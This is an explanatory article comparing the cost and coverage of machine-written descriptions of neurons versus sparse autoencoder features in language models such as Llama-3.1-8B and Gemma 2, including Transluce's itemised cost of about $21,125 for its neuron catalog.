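# The cost of describing every neuron versus every dictionary feature in a language model

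## What are neurons and dictionary features, and how does a machine describe one?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A large language model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so since 2023 several groups have used other language models to do this. One model writes a short English description of an internal unit, and another model tests the description. Repeating this for every unit of a chosen kind produces a catalog that researchers can search for units connected with a topic or with a fault in the model's behavior.

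Such catalogs exist for neurons, which are part of the model, and for dictionary features, which are directions that a separate, smaller network finds in the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns input into output.

### Neurons

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention block first brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector on its own. The MLP expands the vector into a longer hidden layer, and a matrix called the down-projection brings it back to its original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. The architecture fixes the number of neurons.

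Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, an account of the neuron catalog that the nonprofit lab Transluce built for this model, give the formula as

activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

where z is the residual-stream vector that enters the MLP, and w₁ and w₂ are two weight vectors belonging to the neuron. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth switch. It stays close to x when x is large and positive, approaches zero when x is large and negative, and never falls below about −0.28. The other factor, w₂·z, has no such floor. Suppose w₁·z is 2, so that the SiLU term is about 1.76. If w₂·z is 1.5, the activation is 2.64; if w₂·z is −1.5, it is −2.64. Strong activations of either sign are therefore perfectly ordinary.

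A neuron's polarity is the sign of its activation, and the two polarities can mean different things. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose most negative activations are on words about the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound, the town of Kent in Washington State), while its most positive activations are on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A label written for one polarity would be wrong for the other, so they described each separately.

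### Dictionaries and their features

Researchers began training dictionaries because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

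A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that rewrites a mixed vector of this kind as a sum of a few separate directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which documents Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, define it by two equations:

encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is a vector of n activations from one place in the model. The encoder turns it into M numbers, with M much larger than n. The decoder multiplies each number by a separate fixed direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights until the sum, x̂, is close to x. Each of the M directions is a feature. M is the width of the dictionary, which whoever trains it chooses beforehand. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents, to reserve "feature" for the concepts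 that the language model may represent; most other groups use "feature" for the learned direction.

The function σ is what makes a feature's activation non-negative and mostly zero. In the early dictionaries it was the ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero. Small positive values survive a ReLU, so those dictionaries also needed a penalty during training that pushed activations down. Later designs cut harder. A TopK dictionary keeps only the K largest values. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU, which sets everything below a positive threshold to zero and learns a separate threshold for each feature. Its training minimizes

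‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

in which the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term counts the features that are not zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The result is very sparse: Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with dictionaries of up to 131,000 features or more, of which fewer than 60 are active at once. And since no feature goes negative, a feature has only one polarity and needs only one description.

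A dictionary reconstructs the activations at a single place in a layer, called a site. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

Recent work challenges the belief that neurons make a poor unit, partly by disputing what counts as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons set dictionary features against the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. In the hidden layer, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from other directions in the layer (a "privileged basis"). The output coordinates lack this property. Arora and colleagues tested the difference on Llama-3.1-8B with a grammar task in which the model must continue "The parents" with *are*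 and not *is*. They looked for small sets of units that preserve this preference when every other unit is held at its average value. The sets of hidden-layer neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better method for ranking the units, some 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect result, on a par with features from dictionaries trained on the MLP output.

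Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and the units in a small set may not have meanings that can be named. Still, the finding removes one reason to assume that a catalog of neurons must be worse than a catalog of features. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own intermediate values, while a dictionary only approximates the activations at its site and leaves an error that no feature accounts for.

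### Describing one unit

The procedure is much the same for neurons and dictionary features. Choi and colleagues use the positive side of neuron 8,883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an example.

To find out what makes the neuron active, someone first runs the model over a large body of text, records the activation at every token, and keeps the excerpts with the highest peaks, called exemplars. Choi and colleagues drew theirs from a million chatbot conversations and a ten-billion-token sample of web text. The exemplars for this neuron look unrelated: a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, an Italian one about black holes, and an entry in a software bug tracker with the status NOTABUG.

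A language model called the explainer then receives 10 to 20 exemplars, with the strongly activating tokens set between double braces, and describes what they have in common. Choi and colleagues had it write several descriptions for each neuron. For neuron 8,883, one description was technical information or official documentation, another was tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B, and a third was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". The third is plainly the best, because "ab" or its Cyrillic equivalent appears in "able" in the sentence about shareholders, in *nabory*, the Russian word for sets, in the Italian *stabilito*, and in NOTABUG.

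The scorer, also a language model, then tests the candidate descriptions on excerpts that the explainer did not receive. The description listing fragments scored 0.86, the one about capital letters 0.28, and the one about technical documentation 0.01. Writing k candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-k. It improves the catalog but multiplies the work. The example also shows why a catalog without scores would be hard to use, since the description that scored 0.01 reads as sensibly as the others and only the test shows that it is poor.

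Paulo and colleagues follow the same steps for dictionary features but with different settings, giving their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. They also looked at which activation strengths the excerpts should come from. Descriptions written from only the strongest excerpts tend to be concise and specific but miss what the feature does at lower strengths. A wider sample produces descriptions that cover more but are sometimes too broad to be informative. Choi and colleagues list their use of only the strongest excerpts as one of the limitations of their catalog.

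### What the scorer has to do

There are several ways to run the test, and they differ in how much they demand of the scorer.

Simulation demands a number for every token. The scorer receives the description and an excerpt and predicts how active the unit is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the text "Submissions are due September 1st", which has eight tokens, it must produce eight numbers. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a over all tokens of all test excerpts:

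r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √( Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)² )

where s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Choi and colleagues computed it on the 20 strongest held-out excerpts for each polarity plus 5 random ones.

With this mixture, a description that is too broad can still earn a high simulation score. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, illustrated this in a July 2024 blog post with a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can score well because the feature is active on nearly every "stop" in the test excerpts.

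In detection, the scorer uses the description to judge, yes or no, whether the unit is active anywhere in each excerpt. For each feature, EleutherAI mixed 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, with 20 random excerpts on which the feature was inactive, and showed the scorer five at a time. For neuron 8,883, the scorer would have to pick out the NOTABUG line from among unrelated lines, but would not have to know which letters matter.

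Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. In the shareholder notice, marking "ABLE" would be correct, but marking "COPY" would not. A description that names the right tokens but misses the context they must appear in can pass fuzzing and do worse on detection, so EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues run both.

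Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no tests by arguing that a feature is zero almost everywhere, so predicting its activation is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is on at all. That argument suits dictionary features better than neurons, because a gated neuron is hardly ever exactly zero and somebody has to choose a cut-off for counting it as active. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on simulation, the older test, and average accuracy on detection and fuzzing. That correlation is respectable, but the tests could still rank units quite differently. The group also reported that its scorer did very badly at recognizing wrongly marked excerpts, possibly because the task was too hard for it.

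### Where the procedure comes from

This approach goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a project at OpenAI. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active.

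OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports descriptions of 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues quote an average score of 0.151. The announcement's only comment on the resources required is that the overall procedure is "quite compute intensive".

The team thought a better test would be to replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measure how much its output changes. This took too much compute to do widely, so they used the correlation instead. It is doubtful how well the correlation substitutes for that test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the GPT-2 XL descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little evidence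 that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied. Simulation, detection and fuzzing don't test for that role, because they check when a unit is active and not what it does to the output.

In a side experiment that pointed towards dictionaries, Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons, or directions, that GPT-4 could explain well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the search adjusted them to raise that score.

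Choi and colleagues at Transluce later kept describing neurons and scoring the descriptions by simulation, but made both steps cheaper by fine-tuning smaller models to do them. EleutherAI described dictionary features instead, and replaced simulation with the less demanding tests.

### What has to be paid for

The cost of a catalog comes from making the units, describing them and checking the descriptions. Neurons come with the model, but features require training a dictionary for every site of interest, which took 4 to 16 billion tokens of text per dictionary in Gemma Scope. Describing the units means running the model over a corpus to collect exemplars, then calling the explainer once for each feature and twice for each gated neuron, or k times as often under best-of-k. Checking the descriptions means running a scorer, and the cost depends heavily on the test, because simulation uses many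 times more tokens per unit than detection or fuzzing.

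## How many units does each catalog have to cover?

The number of neurons depends only on the number of layers and the size of each MLP's hidden layer, whereas the number of features depends on which dictionaries people chose to train.

### Neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, so a catalog has to cover

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons.

With one description per polarity, Choi and colleagues needed 917,504 descriptions.

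Larger models have more neurons. The first row below gives the count for the catalog that Choi and colleagues built. The counts in the other rows come from multiplying out the layer sizes commonly given for the two bigger Llama-3.1 models and for DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Calculation | Neurons | Descriptions, both polarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 917,504 |
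| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 × 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 4,587,520 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 × 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 13,418,496 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 × 257 × 2,048 + 3 × 18,432 | 30,582,784 | 61,165,568 |

Counting the neurons in DeepSeek-V3 takes a longer calculation because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most layers in such a model contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have 256 of these experts plus one that every token passes through, and each expert has 2,048 neurons. The other three layers have ordinary MLPs with 18,432 neurons each.

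Within the Llama family, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The 405B model has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B model but fewer than fifteen times as many neurons, because each neuron is also bigger. A gated neuron has three weight vectors (w₁, w₂ and its column of the down-projection), each as long as the residual stream, which is 4,096 in the 8B model and 16,384 in the 405B model. DeepSeek-V3 has a much shorter residual stream than the 405B model, at 7,168 numbers per token, and uses its parameters for more neurons instead. It has more than four times as many neurons as the 405B model, with well under twice the parameters.

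A fixed count can still be very large. Describing both sides of every neuron in DeepSeek-V3 would take 61 million descriptions, and the exemplars would also be harder to collect. The router picks 8 of the 256 experts for each token, so a neuron in an average expert processes only one token in 32. Giving that neuron as many chances to be active as a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has would require much more text.

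### Features in Gemma Scope

The number of dictionary features is layers × sites × width, summed over all the widths trained. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million features. For the 2B and 9B models, they covered all three sites in every layer at two widths, and trained other widths only on the residual stream of a few layers. The following sum uses their list of widths, sites and layers.

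| Gemma 2 model | Where | Width | Dictionaries | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 26 layers × 3 sites | 16,384 | 78 | 1,277,952 |
| 2B | 26 layers × 3 sites | 65,536 | 78 | 5,111,808 |
| 2B | residual stream, selected layers | 32,768 to 1,048,576 | 7 | 4,096,000 |
| 9B | 42 layers × 3 sites | 16,384 | 126 | 2,064,384 |
| 9B | 42 layers × 3 sites | 131,072 | 126 | 16,515,072 |
| 9B | residual stream, selected layers | 32,768 to 1,048,576 | 7 | 4,030,464 |
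| 27B | residual stream, 3 layers | 131,072 | 3 | 393,216 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | residual stream, 3 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 | 6 | 442,368 |
| Total | | | 431 | 33,931,264 |

The total leaves out one set of transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder is like a dictionary, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Counting them would add 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 features.

Almost half of the 34 million features come from a single row, the 9B model at width 131,072. Without that row, the catalog would still cover every site in every layer of the 9B model, at the narrower width. Another 6.3 million, nearly a fifth of the total, come from six dictionaries of about a million features each.

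Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 sets of weights, far more than 431, because they trained several dictionaries for each combination of model, layer, site and width. These dictionaries used different values of the sparsity coefficient λ, so that users could choose among them. Each value requires a separate training run, which produces its own set of directions. The figure of 30 million counts only one sparsity level per dictionary. If the extra levels were spread evenly over the widths, 2,000 sets of weights would contain roughly 157 million directions. Anyone labeling Gemma Scope therefore has to choose a sparsity level first or pay to describe several versions of the same dictionary.

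### Features in Llama Scope

The two totals so far are not directly comparable because Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1 are different models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) documents dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B itself, trained at four positions in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream after the MLP, and a transcoder across the MLP. Each position has dictionaries of two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 features, which are 8 and 32 times the length of the residual stream.

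32 layers × 4 positions × 2 widths = 256 dictionaries

32 × 4 × (32,768 + 131,072) = 20,971,520 features

A catalog of all 21 million features would need about 23 descriptions for every one in the two-sided neuron catalog. A quarter of these features belong to transcoders, and the other 15,728,640 belong to the 192 dictionaries in the strict sense.

The picture changes if one looks only at the part of the model where neurons are found. The narrower dictionaries on the MLP output hold

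32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 features,

only 14 percent more than the 917,504 descriptions for neurons. Per layer, that is 32,768 features against 28,672 neuron sides. The factor of 23 arises because He and colleagues covered four positions instead of one, and because adding the wider dictionaries multiplies the number of features at each position by five. Both were decisions about what to release, and a group with less money could have decided otherwise.

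Choi and colleagues worked on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, while He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the base version. This doesn't affect the counts, because both versions have the same architecture. It also seems to matter little for the dictionaries. He and colleagues ran their residual-stream dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model with 4,000 chat histories and found no significant loss of quality except in the last layer.

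### What each count leaves out

A neuron catalog covers only the MLP blocks. Attention blocks have no neurons in this sense, so the information they carry from one token to another gets no entry of its own, although it may show up indirectly in the entries for MLP neurons that respond to it. A concept that the model spreads over several neurons likewise gets no entry of its own. Dictionaries on the attention output and the residual stream cover the information that attention carries, and all dictionaries are meant to capture concepts spread over several neurons. Some of the extra features in Llama Scope therefore describe things that a neuron catalog has no entry for.

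Other entries in a layer-by-layer catalog repeat earlier ones. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so dictionaries trained on the stream after layer 9 and after layer 10 will probably find many of the same directions, and the catalog would describe them again each time. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 30 million features likely overlap, but they don't estimate how many.

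Llama Scope gives an example of overlap at a single site. It starts with a feature in layer 15 that is active on historical events harmful to humanity, and collects 36 features with similar directions from three dictionaries: the narrow and wide ones from its release, and a narrow one of an older design trained for comparison. GPT-4o described what each feature was active on. It labeled four of them "COVID-19", one "Coronavirus", three "Pandemics", three "World War II" and one "Second World War". Features with identical labels may well differ in ways the labels don't capture. But someone searching such a catalog for pandemics would get eight features with similar directions at one site, and the catalog's owner would have paid to describe each one.

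### Why no width is the correct one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different widths trained on the same site. They found that the idea of a right number of features for each site fails for both narrower and wider dictionaries. If there were a right number, a dictionary that was too narrow would miss some features, and one that was too wide would have nothing left to find. Without one, a count of features is harder to judge.

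In a procedure they call stitching, Leask and colleagues added a feature from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature had added information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it rose, the narrower dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Testing all combinations would have taken too much compute, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, features whose similarity to everything in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. They moved up in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and at every step the wider dictionary contained both new features and reworked versions of old ones. New features appear regardless of the cut-off, but the exact proportions depend on it. They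 chose the cut-off by inspection and set it at 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

A wider dictionary can also keep filling up with features that combine simpler ones and represent nothing new. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A wider one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors the nine, although they express nothing that the six did not. With three sizes as well, there would be nine basic features and 27 combinations.

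Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training small dictionaries on the feature directions of a larger dictionary. Many features split into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

He and colleagues give a more favorable example from layer 15, where their wide dictionary has a feature that is active only on Brexit. The most similar feature in the narrow dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. They conclude that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features rather than just recombining existing ones. Leask and colleagues would agree that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features. But the Brexit feature could itself be a compound, perhaps of British politics and referendums, and comparing it with only the most similar feature cannot rule this out.

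Leask and colleagues call the choice of width "subjective" and advise researchers to try several to see which suits their task. This advice is sensible for a researcher with a particular task but less helpful to someone publishing a general catalog, because neither 32,768 nor 131,072 is the true number of features at the site. Projects accordingly use different widths. In a comparison of earlier work, He and colleagues list widths of 1, 4 and 34 million at one middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and of 128,000, 1 million and 16 million at one late layer of GPT-4. The largest of these dictionaries has about as many features as all 431 Gemma Scope dictionaries combined.

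### Whether a second training run finds the same features

Even at a fixed width, dictionaries can learn different features if their training starts from different random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. To measure this difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

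Two dictionaries with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model discussed here, shared only 30 percent of their features. By that standard, the two runs together found about 223,000 different features. On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, dictionaries with 32,768 features shared 42 percent, and the overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionaries wider. They also trained nine dictionaries on that model, and about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

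Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a vague description about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. A catalog based on that other dictionary would have had no entry for the country names.

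Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is too pessimistic, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries trained on a language model's activations. That figure is the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 percent. A pair with a similarity of 0.65 counts as 0.65 in the average, but Paulo and Belrose would count it as not shared. Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that two TopK dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their features, if they reconstruct suitable data without error and no two sparse combinations of features give the same result. Real dictionaries do leave some error, so the argument describes an ideal case.

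The most detailed measurements so far come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. On average, a feature had a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. The comparable figures from Paulo and Belrose are 42 and 30 percent, though the criterion here was slightly more lenient because it compared only decoder directions. The three figures fit the trend Paulo and Belrose describe, in which dictionaries from different runs agree more when the model is smaller or the dictionaries are narrower. This is a problem for large catalogs, because the widest dictionaries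 cost the most to label and are the least likely to come out the same in a second run.

More training does not solve the problem, because the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The share was 3 to 5 percent for JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind used in Gemma Scope, and less than 1 percent for the older design with a ReLU and a penalty on activations. However, the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK at comparable sparsity.

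More reassuringly, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that almost never reappear do little individually. Removing a large number of them barely affected the reconstruction, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. As a group, the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, which each run seems to divide up differently. The researchers then pooled features from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. This method makes the choice of features for a catalog less arbitrary, but it requires several training runs per site, and someone still has to choose how many features to keep.

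DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so it is hard to tell from the release whether the same features would appear with a different seed. The shared seed may partly explain why some features in neighboring layers are similar, and it makes it difficult to estimate how many of the 34 million features are duplicates.

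Neuron labels can remain usable longer than feature labels, which matters to whoever pays for them. A description of neuron 8,883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct applies to every copy of that model, because Meta trained the weights once and published them. Song and colleagues point out that when dictionary features change between training runs, researchers have to identify and label them again for each new dictionary.

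## What did it cost to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B?

Transluce's catalog of neuron descriptions, published in October 2024, cost about $21,125 in computing, or $0.046 for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues report the token counts, GPU hours and payments behind this figure. Most of the money went to running a cheap commercial model on 23 million prompts.

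### Collecting the excerpts

The million chatbot conversations came from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the ten billion tokens of filtered web text came from FineWeb. Choi and colleagues used both because the model had been trained on web text and then turned into a chatbot, and they wanted to see as many kinds of neuron behavior as possible.

Each conversation excerpt consisted of the conversation's first 95 tokens, including a standard 30-token opening that Llama's chat format places before the user's message. Each web excerpt consisted of 65 tokens from a page with the same opening added in front, so that the model processed the web text as if a user had typed it.

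They split the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for a final test. In each part, they collected the strongest excerpts for each polarity.

### Writing 25 candidates for each polarity

The explainer was GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 had received excerpts as lists of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues suspected that the numbers made the text hard to read. They instead marked the strongly activating tokens with braces, which led to better descriptions and presumably shorter prompts.

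Other ways of using more tokens on each description didn't help either. Scores fell when prompts included several worked examples instead of one, and when the model was asked to reason in steps before answering. The team guesses that both changes make the candidates more alike, which leaves less to choose from, but admits that this can't explain why extra examples lower scores even when the model writes only one candidate.

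To get a better explainer, they had the ordinary GPT-4o mini write 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 random neurons, kept the highest-scoring one each time, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these winners. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples, here to make it write more descriptions like the winning ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron:

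458,752 × 2 × 25 = 22,937,600 candidates

Each candidate came from a new random draw of 10 to 20 excerpts, again to make the candidates differ. The prompts no longer contained a worked example.

### A simulator small enough to run 23 million times

To simulate a neuron's activation at a token, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had prompted a large language model and averaged the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model gave to each number as its answer:

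s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 10·p(10)

Most commercial models can't be used for this because their owners don't reveal the probabilities. An open model must be large to do the task from instructions alone, and the prompt must be long, with a separator and a placeholder for every token. Choi and colleagues found this approach too slow and expensive for 25 candidates per polarity.

The team instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output an activation level directly at each token, given only the description and the excerpt. Training data was hard to find because a simulator should learn from accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to tell which descriptions were accurate.

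They solved this by training two simulators. They trained the first on excerpts from 2,109 neurons, each paired with a randomly chosen candidate description. That simulator was good enough to rank the candidate descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and they trained the final simulator on the top-ranked descriptions.

Scoring all the candidates with the small simulator cost $5,174. Using Llama-3.1-70B would have cost at least $45,000, even without counting the longer prompts, because a model with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion.

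### The bill

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read by the explainer | 50,790,957,498 tokens | $0.30 per million | $15,237 | 72.1% |
| Text written by the explainer | 595,097,963 tokens | $1.20 per million | $714 | 3.4% |
| Scoring on A100 GPUs | 2,891 hours | $1.79 per hour | $5,174 | 24.5% |
| Total | | | $21,125 | 100% |

Choi and colleagues report the quantities, a single payment of $15,951.40 for the explainer, and the payment for the GPUs. The price per GPU hour follows by division. The token prices are those that OpenAI's *Pricing* lists for the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini, and they reproduce the payment to the cent:

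50,790.957498 × $0.30 + 595.097963 × $1.20 = $15,951.40

The ordinary GPT-4o mini costs exactly half as much per token, so the match also confirms that the team paid the fine-tuned rate. That price list is from September 2026, almost two years after the catalog, but OpenAI seems not to have changed its prices for this generation of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the same training, input and output prices for the larger GPT-4o as the later list.

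The GPU time was spread over eight machines with eight A100s each. If all 64 GPUs ran at once, the scoring took less than two days.

Dividing by the number of candidates gives about 2,214 tokens read and 26 tokens written for each one, and 0.45 seconds of GPU time to score it. In dollars:

| | One candidate | One polarity (25 candidates) | One neuron (50 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $0.00070 | $0.0174 | $0.0348 |
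| Scoring | $0.00023 | $0.0056 | $0.0113 |
| Total | $0.00092 | $0.0230 | $0.0460 |

The explainer's input was 85 times as long as its output, so input tokens made up most of the bill even though they were cheaper than output tokens. Drawing new excerpts for every candidate made the candidates more varied, but it required paying for a new prompt for each one.

The descriptions would cost less with OpenAI's batch processing, which is half price and meant for large jobs that don't need an immediate answer. At the batch rate for the same fine-tuned model, running the explainer would cost $7,976, and the whole catalog would cost about $13,150.

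### What the extra candidates buy

Best-of-25 multiplies the cost of both explaining and scoring by 25. With one candidate per polarity, the explainer would have cost $638. The descriptions would still have needed scores for the catalog, even with no candidates to choose between, and scoring them would have taken 116 GPU hours, or $207.

| Candidates per polarity | Writing | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
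| 1 | $638 | $207 | $845 |
| 5 | $3,190 | $1,035 | $4,225 |
| 25 | $15,951 | $5,174 | $21,125 |
| 50 | $31,903 | $10,348 | $42,251 |

So 96 percent of the money was spent on having several candidate descriptions to choose from. Neuron 8,883 in layer 31, which is active on "ab", shows why this can be worth the money. Choi and colleagues list five candidates for its positive side, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. Picking one at random gives an average score of 0.25. Keeping the best of two random picks raises the average to 0.45, the best of three to 0.61, the best of four to 0.74, and the best of all five to 0.86. Each additional candidate adds less than the one before.

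The same thing happens across the whole model, and very regularly. The team averaged the best score over both polarities of 2,000 random neurons and found that it follows a power law in k, the number of candidates. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, so it has the form

score(k) = c − a·k^(−b)

where c is the ceiling and a and b are positive constants. They fitted the curve to the scores for up to 25 candidates, using the explainer without fine-tuning, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. This is useful for planning a catalog. A lab can measure a few thousand neurons, fit the curve, and see what a larger k would achieve before paying for it.

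Fine-tuning the explainer on winning descriptions raises the average score at every number of candidates, and also raises the maximum score it can reach. Choi and colleagues estimate that the ordinary GPT-4o mini would need 150 candidates to match the average score the fine-tuned one reaches with 50. Each token costs twice as much with the fine-tuned model. At the unit costs above, writing and scoring 50 candidates from the fine-tuned model costs about $0.046 per polarity, almost half less than the $0.086 or so for 150 from the ordinary one.

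The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way, using the catalog's descriptions of 8,000 neurons. This 8B explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini that had produced its training data. They still used GPT-4o mini for the catalog because it turned out to be faster. Its speed depended on how many requests OpenAI would accept rather than on how many GPUs the team had.

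Selection also inflates the scores a little. The candidate description that scores best on 25 excerpts may do so partly by luck, and almost all the scores that Choi and colleagues report come from the same excerpts they used to pick the winners. They scored the winners again on the test excerpts for 100 random neurons, and the two scores differed by only 0.04 on average. They didn't do this for the entire catalog because they estimated it would take 116 GPU hours. At $1.79 an hour, that is about one percent of what they had already spent, so scoring every winner on separate excerpts looks like a cheap improvement for anyone building a similar catalog.

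### How a person compares

Choi and colleagues also had four human experts try describing some neurons. The one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a member of the team, then described 100 random neurons, one polarity each. This took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. The annotator saw the same pool of excerpts as the explainer and could use the simulator, revising each description until its score stopped improving.

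On the test excerpts, the human descriptions scored 0.55 on average and the automated ones 0.61. The automated description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons. For a neuron active on text about reinforcement learning, the automated description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with a few examples in brackets, and scored 0.83. The human description listed similar terms but also vaguer ones, such as "efficiency" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74.

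The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions and may have scored their style higher, which is one reason not to conclude that the model understands neurons better than the expert does. The team therefore scored everything again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training. All the scores were lower, at 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. The statistical evidence for the automated descriptions' advantage was also weaker (p = 0.02, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ before).

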